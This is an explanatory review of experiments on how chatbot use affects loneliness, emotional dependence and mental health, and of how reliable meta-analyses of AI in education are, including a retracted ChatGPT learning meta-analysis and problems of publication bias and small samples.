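Researchers at MIT and OpenAI addressed this problem by deciding for people what kind of chatbot they would use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation:

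- The chatbot communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive.
- Participants discussed whatever they liked, a set personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for) or a set impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology).

The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being without it) and problematic use (compulsive use that disrupts someone's life). Dependence and problematic use started low, averaging 1.45 and 1.20 after the first week on scales that start at 1.

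The table shows the differences between conditions at the end of the study, adjusted for participants' earlier scores and how long they talked each day.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

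These differences are statistically significant but tiny. Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so a difference of 0.04 is about 0.05 standard deviations. The kind of chatbot made little difference to how lonely people felt after a month.

On average, participants ended the study slightly less lonely, but they also socialized slightly less. We can't attribute either change to ChatGPT, because everyone used it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could have caused both.

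### Why time spent is different from assigned conditions

Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and showed more dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk, averaging from 1 minute to almost 28 minutes a day, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but that adjustment can't account for what happened to them later. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have become lonelier and also had more free evenings to spend using ChatGPT.

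Adjusting for time also complicates the comparison between voice and text, because it leaves out any effect the voice has on loneliness by making people talk for longer. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, and the voice itself probably caused the difference. If each extra minute raised loneliness by 0.02 points, the additional 1.8 minutes would add about 0.04 points and cancel the voice's apparent advantage of 0.03.

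Holding time constant can also make the groups less alike. Someone who spends ten minutes a day typing to a chatbot may have a stronger need for company than someone who spends ten minutes talking to one with an entertaining voice. The voice users could then look less lonely because they needed company less to begin with. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text would avoid both problems. To learn whether time itself matters, researchers would have to assign people to talk for different lengths of time, such as five or thirty minutes a day.

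A shorter study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), found the opposite association. People who sent more messages to a companion chatbot had a larger drop in loneliness over the week. But they may have sent more messages because they found the conversations comforting, and people in the longer study may have talked more because they were unhappy. We can't tell from either study what effect an extra ten minutes would have.

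### Warm chatbots and growing attachment

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of the open model Llama for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer ones expressed emotions, joked and talked about "experiences" of their own. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or UK politics.

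The warm versions made people feel better right after a conversation, but this benefit faded over the weeks. They were at first 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. People with warm versions still reported more sadness when conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100) and more interest in future AI companionship. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, while the warmest put some people off.

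None of this improved mental health. After four weeks, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being was the same with the warm and cold versions. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, which rules out all but very small average differences. The score for loneliness and social contact didn't differ detectably either.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that people can come to want the AI more while liking it less, as happens in addiction. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would produce one additional case. However, they measured "wanting" once a week as sadness at the end of conversations, and it rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support calling this dependency. Although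 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI, that doesn't show dependency either, since some people say goodbye out of politeness.

### Talking about personal problems

After a month of conversations with an AI, participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11). To see whether the emotional conversations had done harm, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. The emotional group's health was about the same as theirs, and the politics group's was better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the emotional group missed out on a benefit rather than suffered harm, but they did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

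In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most received advice about their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Right afterwards, those who had received advice felt slightly worse than the control group. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters of them said they had followed the advice, but the two groups no longer differed in well-being.

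The advice may still have been useful. Someone who asks for a pay rise may be better off without scoring higher on a well-being questionnaire two weeks later. Because the control group also talked to GPT-4o, the experiment can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) registered a trial that does include a control group, which carries on as usual. The other group is asked to have a personal conversation with AI every day for 28 days. In a large experiment of this design, French adults who had the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group, and ate dinner alone more often.

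Of the experiments described here, this one gives the most direct evidence that personal conversations with AI can harm ordinary adults. It doesn't necessarily contradict the emulated trial, where frequent users might have used AI to summarize documents or write code. The AI may not have caused the harm, since being asked to think about your personal life every day could lower your mood even if you wrote in a notebook instead. Adding a group that keeps a diary would separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of dwelling on problems.

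UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment in which some first-year university students texted another student they didn't know, while others texted "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Loneliness fell over time among students who texted a person but not among those who texted Sam. Lonely people who talk to chatbots instead of strangers could therefore miss out on this reduction in loneliness, even if the chatbot does no direct harm.

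Uneven dropout weakens the more encouraging result from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, even though participants were randomly assigned. Within a week, 23% of the people assigned to the chatbot dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group. If people who disliked the chatbot or felt worse were more likely to leave, the results would overstate its benefits. The researchers matched the remaining participants on demographic characteristics, but people of the same age and gender can react to a chatbot very differently. They also repeated their analysis with people who hadn't completed all seven days, which is a better check if enough of them answered the later questions.

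### Treating symptoms with a chatbot

Therapy chatbots have a different purpose from companions, and researchers test them on people who are already unwell. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI, Therabot, which draws on established forms of psychotherapy. According to *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), the researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants to use Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks, or to join a waiting list. The 106 people who used Therabot improved significantly.

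Comparing treated people with those on a waiting list accounts for some of the improvement that would have happened anyway. People often volunteer for a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many then recover somewhat without treatment. But people on the waiting list know they are getting nothing yet, while those being treated expect to feel better and have something to do every day. Some of the people waiting may also put off looking for other help.

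A trial with an active control gives the comparison group a plausible alternative to the treatment being tested. In an invented example, everyone starts with a PHQ-9 depression score of 16. After a month, the average is 14 on the waiting list, 11 among people who do self-help exercises and 10 among people who use a chatbot. The chatbot's benefit is 4 points compared with waiting but only 1 point compared with the exercises. The 4-point difference may matter most to a patient who has no other help available, but a health service that already offers self-help exercises needs to know the 1-point difference.

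National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists the researchers' three explanations for Therabot's success: it is based on proven therapies, it is always available, and it can hold a natural, personalized conversation. The trial can't separate the effects of these from each other or from the benefit of expecting to improve. Participants said they trusted Therabot about as much as people trust a therapist, but the trial had no group treated by a therapist, so it doesn't show that Therabot works as well as one.

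### Well-being apps for students

Other apps are meant to keep healthy people well. Cachia and colleagues tested one called Flourish on 486 undergraduates at three US institutions in autumn 2024. A randomly chosen group had access to the app for six weeks, and the rest were on a waiting list. Its chatbot, Sunnie, chats with students about their mood and then suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or complimenting someone.

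After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group (d = 0.33), so the average app user felt better than about 63% of the students without it. Loneliness, belonging and resilience also improved more in the app group. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly (all p ≥ 0.46).

The positive results need confirmation. The paper's main table contains eleven tests. The significant results have p-values between 0.013 and 0.040, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. That correction may be too severe, because the outcomes are related and nearly all moved in the expected direction. The students also knew whether they had the app, and they rated their own feelings. Two authors work for the company that makes Flourish and a third owns shares in it, although researchers without such ties collected the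 data.

In a 14-day trial by Chan and colleagues (2026), 134 university students either discussed their social dilemmas with one of three AI companions or wrote about them in a journal without AI. According to a Stanford review of AI in education by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, all three companions improved students' confidence in social situations. The companion that asked empathetic questions reduced negative feelings most, while the one that affirmed what students said increased positive feelings most. The control group also reflected on its problems, so reflection alone is less likely to explain any advantage of the AI groups. But each of the four groups had only about 33 students, too few to compare the companions precisely.

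Walker and colleagues conclude that well-being tools can improve resilience and social connection, but have not been shown to reduce depression, anxiety or stress. Their conclusion about these symptoms rests only on Cachia and colleagues' trial. That trial's result doesn't conflict with the Therabot result, because most of the students weren't ill at the start and so had little room to improve. They also used Flourish for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week. Walker and colleagues add that these trials don't show how using AI for schoolwork affects students' emotional development.

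### Rare harms that averages can hide

News reports and lawsuits have linked chatbots to delusions and suicides. The trials described here can't show whether chatbots contribute to these cases, because they are too small and mostly involved people who were not in crisis. If nobody in a trial of 2,000 people had a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 in 1,000 (3 divided by 2,000, a standard approximation for the upper end of a 95% interval). Among a billion users, that would be about 1.5 million people.

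Individual cases are also hard to interpret without a comparison group. In Luettgau and colleagues' experiment, about 6% to 8% of participants either rose above the clinical threshold for depression or anxiety within two to three weeks or got noticeably worse. The rates were very similar among those who had received personal advice and those who had talked about hobbies, but someone who knew only about the first group might have blamed the AI.

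Luettgau and colleagues also filtered out potentially harmful replies. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one. A single filtered conversation is a poor guide to what happens when someone with delusions talks to an unfiltered chatbot for hours every night. Researchers could study that by comparing the chat records of people who had a crisis with those of similar people who didn't.

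### Mood, dependence and thinking

The experiments by Fang, Kirk, Luettgau and Cachia measured feelings, social contact and attitudes to AI. None tested whether changes in mood or attachment affected reasoning, so they can't show whether someone who becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot also thinks less critically.

Fang and colleagues found that people assigned impersonal topics became more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than those who could choose their topics, mainly among participants who talked to it for longer. They wonder whether this reflects "cognitive dependence", in which people increasingly rely on AI to solve problems and make decisions, and lose confidence in their own judgment, but they leave the question for future research. Participants also chose how long they talked to ChatGPT.

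Depression could also distort surveys of critical thinking. Depressed people often have trouble concentrating, a symptom the PHQ-9 includes. A depressed student might use ChatGPT more because assignments feel exhausting, and do worse on a reasoning test because of poor concentration. If a survey doesn't measure depression, researchers could mistake this for an effect of AI on thinking. Researchers running a month-long trial could check for such an effect by testing participants' reasoning without AI at the start and end, then comparing the changes in those assigned to a chatbot with the changes in those who carried on as usual.

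## Systematic reviews and the limits of the samples

A meta-analysis can estimate an average effect more precisely than any of the small studies it combines, but the average means little unless those studies measured the same thing reasonably well. Many reviews of AI and learning do not meet that condition, including one of the most widely read, which its journal retracted in April 2026.

### The retracted meta-analysis

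In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University in China published a meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT in education. They reported a large improvement in learning performance (g = 0.867) and moderate improvements in students' perceptions of learning (g = 0.456) and in higher-order thinking (g = 0.457), which usually means skills such as analysis, evaluation and problem solving. They suggested that governments promote ChatGPT in schools and universities. According to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026), readers accessed the paper 492,000 times and other publications cited it 270 times.

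The journal, *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. In its retraction note, quoted in 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026), the journal cited "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" and said that Wang and Fan had not answered its messages. It did not list the discrepancies, but critics had already described many.

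Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic called for the retraction of Wang and Fan's paper in *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, after two weeks of correspondence with the pair had resolved nothing. They found many mistakes in the data taken from the original studies. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), they also noticed that Wang and Fan's chart of results implied an average effect of about 0.5, not 0.867, and that the pair had weighted the studies wrongly.

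In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) went back to the original studies and found that the 51 articles included a duplicate, a paper that another journal had retracted, a paper that did not compare people with and without ChatGPT, and another meta-analysis. In two more, the students did not use ChatGPT themselves but learned from material designed with its help.

Correcting these mistakes would still leave publication bias. Within a week of the paper's publication, František Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed its data in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. After they adjusted for the bias, all three effects shrank greatly and the evidence for any benefit disappeared.

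Small studies make this bias worse. GovTech cites a count by the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi, who found that 33 of the 51 studies had fewer than 35 students using ChatGPT. Suppose the true effect of ChatGPT on learning is d = 0.2 and many teams test it with 35 students in each group. Their results would vary by chance around 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. A result would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and only about one team in eight would get one that large. If journals published only the significant results, the average published effect would be about 0.6, three times the true effect.

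### Averaging studies that measured different things

A pooled average can mislead even if every study is accurate. Here are three invented experiments:

| ChatGPT group | Control group | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Translated a text with ChatGPT during the final test | Translated it by hand | 1.8 |
| Got ChatGPT's comments on practice essays | Got no comments | 0.7 |
| Practised with ChatGPT, then sat an exam without it | Practised and sat the exam without it | 0.1 |

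The simple average is 0.87, the same as Wang and Fan's result. But the first experiment measured how well students performed with assistance, and the second may only show that comments help, whoever writes them. Only the third isolates what students learned from practising with ChatGPT, and its effect is close to zero.

Lawson and colleagues describe a real study that resembles the first row. One group of students translated their test passage with ChatGPT, while the others had no technological help. Of the 46 usable comparisons from Wang and Fan's articles, eight let students use ChatGPT in the final test and another ten did not test learning directly. The remaining 28 measured what students could do alone.

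### Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis

A similar meta-analysis, Deng and colleagues' *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* (2025), reviewed 69 studies and pooled 62 of them. It found an average benefit of 0.70 for academic performance. This doesn't independently confirm Wang and Fan's result, because 31 of their 51 articles were also among Deng's. Tuomi (2025), in *What counts as evidence in AI & ED*, noticed that Wang and Fan had also copied Deng's search terms, including the spelling mistakes.

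Deng and colleagues also report gains in "higher-order thinking propensities". These are thinking habits, not tested skills, so students could report thinking more critically with ChatGPT without reasoning any better.

Lawson and colleagues examined 63 comparisons from this meta-analysis. In 14, the original researchers did not measure learning directly, often using questionnaires about motivation, confidence or perceived learning instead. One paper was unclear about its measure, and in seven comparisons students could use ChatGPT during the test. Of the remaining 41, the ChatGPT group did significantly better in 27 and significantly worse in two.

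However, the two groups had often received different teaching. Lawson and colleagues checked whether the groups had comparable teaching methods, equal practice for the test and equal study time. Only one of the 27 favourable comparisons clearly met all three conditions. Eleven failed at least one, and the papers on the other 15 gave too little information to tell. Where teaching methods differed, the ChatGPT group nearly always had the advantage, for instance because only its members received feedback.

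A study that left out details may still have been fair. Only six of the 63 comparisons clearly met the three conditions, but 43 would pass if the missing details were all favourable. An unequal comparison can also be useful to a school whose teachers have no time to comment on every draft, because the school needs to know whether ChatGPT's comments are better than none. Such a comparison can show that the intervention as a whole works, but not that ChatGPT works better than comments from a person.

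In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević, Drachsler and colleagues (2025) checked some of Deng's studies and likewise found that only a small minority had a clear treatment, a clear control condition and a valid measure of learning. Researchers who write their own tests can also unintentionally make them resemble what the AI group practised, which would inflate the measured benefit. According to *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights*, only 12% of the studies in two large meta-analyses used standardized achievement tests, and 10% used real outcomes such as course grades.

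### Newer pooled estimates

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (2026), Bartoš and colleagues later combined 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses of AI and learning. After they adjusted for publication bias, the average benefit was 0.196, about a third of the unadjusted figure. They estimate that the effect in a new study could fall anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9. If effects follow a bell curve over that range, AI would lower learning in about four studies in ten.

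The adjustment could be too strong. It treats unusually large effects in small studies as a sign of missing results, but small studies may have larger effects because their teaching is more intensive. It also can't correct the results of studies that let students use AI during the test.

Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA*, are more optimistic about mathematics. They update their meta-analysis every two months, and the sixth version, from November 2026, covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants. They exclude studies with implausible data unless the studies' researchers can explain the data, and they found no evidence of publication bias. The average benefit was 0.52, but it was 0.68 when AI supplemented a teacher's lessons and only 0.09 when AI replaced the teacher.

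Seventeen of the 37 studies were not randomized. The individually randomized ones had an average effect of 0.35, although the data are too weak to show that study design made a difference. Strohmaier and colleagues compared results by 13 features of the studies, but not by whether students could use AI in the test.

That omission could matter. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of learning to program, three of which allowed AI in the final exam. Whether the exam allowed AI influenced the results more than any other study feature examined.

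| Meta-analysis | Subject | Average effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Fan (retracted) | All subjects | 0.87 |
| Deng and colleagues | All subjects | 0.70 |
| Strohmaier and colleagues | Mathematics | 0.52 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.72) |
| Bartoš and colleagues, adjusted | All subjects | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Maier and colleagues | Programming | 0.14 (−0.18 to 0.47) |

These problems are common across the field. Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* describes an audit of 14 meta-analyses by Patrick O'Neill, who concluded that none provided a valid basis for its claims.

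### The Stanford review

Walker and colleagues took a different approach in Stanford's review of November 2026. Instead of calculating an average, they selected studies for the quality of their design and described the results. They started with 868 papers published between October 2025 and June 2026, of which 201 were randomized or quasi-experimental. (A quasi-experiment compares groups that researchers did not assign at random.)

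An AI model screened 185 of these and passed 81. The team added the other 16 without AI screening, so 97 papers went to human reviewers, who kept 32. Adding the 20 papers selected by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* brought the total to 52. The reviewers based their standard on guidelines from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government programme that assesses education research. They checked, for example, whether the groups were similar at the start and whether anything besides the AI differed between them.

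Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help learning when students use it to understand new material than when they have it produce their work, but that neither use helps consistently. Students often enjoy learning with AI more even when they don't learn more. Features such as interactive exercises and guidance on using the tool look promising, but the evidence doesn't show which matter most.

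Two studies in the review measured reasoning, with opposite results. Stadler and colleagues (2024) had 91 university students research a scientific topic for 20 minutes, and those who used ChatGPT gave weaker arguments for their recommendations than those who used Google. Kao and colleagues (2025) had 90 Taiwanese tenth-graders do inquiry exercises. Students who used ChatGPT's Study Mode, which asked them questions and gave feedback, scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than those who got feedback from classmates or no intervention. The results fit the idea that AI helps reasoning when it prompts students to think, but the studies also differed in age group, task and comparison.

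Not all results support the advice to give hints instead of answers. Cao and colleagues (2026) found that 199 US college students learned more from immediate answers with explanations than from a chatbot that began with encouragement and hints. The Turkish maths experiment found the opposite, but its plain chatbot often gave wrong answers. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of a student chatbot in the review, with 6,997 US middle-school students. They found that an AI tutor offering hints and explanations slowed practice and did not improve overall results on a later test.

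AI can affect students who don't use it themselves. In a Turkish trial with 193 teachers, Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave some of the teachers a chatbot for a semester. These teachers used it mainly to generate teaching materials, and their students became less motivated and less confident. Exam scores did not change on average, but they fell among students whose teachers had performed below average before the trial.

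Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the AI screening in their review may have rejected good studies, and that they may have missed journal papers because their collection consists mostly of preprints. Their standard also does not guarantee a large sample or a good measure of learning, and one of the new studies had only 20 participants. Walker and colleagues also cite Kosmyna and colleagues' EEG study as evidence that AI users do worse on later tests, although that study did not test learning.

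### How many participants a study needs

Many of these studies are too small to detect a realistic effect. Suppose AI changes learning by d = 0.2, about the size of Bartoš and colleagues' adjusted estimate. This would move an average student ahead of about 58% of the comparison group, enough for a school to care about. With two equal groups, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group needs

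n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392 people.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. A study therefore needs about 400 people per group, or 800 in total, to detect an effect of 0.2. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would require four times as many.

Studies that assign whole classes need still more students. If 10% of the variation in scores lies between classes of 25, a study needs 3.4 times as many students (1 + 24 × 0.1). Each group would then need more than 1,300 students, or about 53 classes.

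Half of the 28 new student studies in the Stanford review had fewer than 150 participants in total. A study with 80 people in each of two groups has about a 24% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. Even if AI improved learning by that much in every classroom, about three in four such studies would show no significant benefit. A reviewer who counted significant results would then call the evidence mixed. Some of the inconsistency that Walker and colleagues found may come from small samples rather than real differences between tools or students.

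### Students, paid volunteers and the people left out

Much of the evidence comes from university students and people recruited through websites such as Prolific. Students are easy to test, and their reading and writing skills may help them use AI well. Anand and Idan (2026) found that undergraduates who were better at prompting a chatbot and checking its answers learned more from it. Results from such students could give too favourable a picture of AI's effects on people with weaker skills.

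Paid volunteers may create the opposite bias. They can earn more by finishing quickly and will probably never need what a study teaches, so they have reason to copy an answer. Studies that use them could therefore overstate how much people rely on AI when the result matters to them. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment and feedback roughly doubled how often people rejected wrong advice.

Few studies have included young children. None of the 28 new student studies in the Stanford review included children below fifth grade, and only five took place in US schools. An adult who gives a fraction problem to a chatbot has usually learned fractions already, but a child who does so may never learn them. Studies of adults could therefore understate the harm of unsupervised use by children, and could also understate the benefits of well-planned lessons. In Strohmaier and colleagues' meta-analysis,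 the 12 studies that included children of primary-school age or younger had an average effect of 0.83, compared with 0.33 in secondary school.

Older adults are also rare in the experiments. They built their skills before chatbots existed, so studies of students may overstate how much they stand to lose. But these studies may understate the risk for older people who have less experience with AI or declining memory, since they could find it harder to catch the AI's mistakes.

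### Short studies and older models

Most experiments last minutes to weeks. A Microsoft report on learning outcomes (2025) noted that no long-term data existed yet, and Walker and colleagues still found no evidence on whether learning gains last. Short studies can exaggerate benefits, because students may work harder with a tool that is new to them. They can also miss harm that builds up slowly as people skip practice, and benefits that appear only after people learn to use the tool well.

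In mathematics, longer programmes had better results. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate a benefit of 0.39 after one hour of teaching, rising by 0.14 each time the hours double, which gives 0.67 after four hours. But they compared different programmes, and the longer ones may also have been better planned.

Brief laboratory tasks can also overstate how much AI helps at work. Maier and colleagues found that coding assistants raised productivity by 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, but by only 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither of the last two effects was statistically significant.

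Many studies used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. These models made more mistakes than newer ones, so the studies probably understate how well people now perform with AI. The effect on learning is harder to predict. A newer model gives more accurate explanations, but it can also finish assignments that an older one could only partly complete, so students may get even less practice. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate a benefit of 0.42 for models from 2022 and 0.74 for those from 2025, but their data are only slightly stronger evidence for a real difference between model years than for chance variation.

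### Hidden AI use and preprints

Control groups may include people who use AI without permission, as they did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies. This usually makes any effect look smaller, whether AI helps or harms. If 35% of a control group used AI as the AI group did, a true difference of 0.30 would appear as about 0.20 (0.30 × 0.65). If people who had used AI earlier in the study cheat more on the final test than the control group does, their cheating could hide a loss.

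Many of the results come from preprints. Walker and colleagues mark only two of their 32 new papers as peer-reviewed. Unreviewed mistakes can push results in either direction, but preprints may also reduce publication bias, because researchers can post disappointing results that a journal might reject. Wang and Fan's paper passed peer review despite its errors, and the journal retracted it almost a year after publication. Strohmaier and colleagues can correct their meta-analysis faster by posting new versions, and they removed two studies in the sixth.
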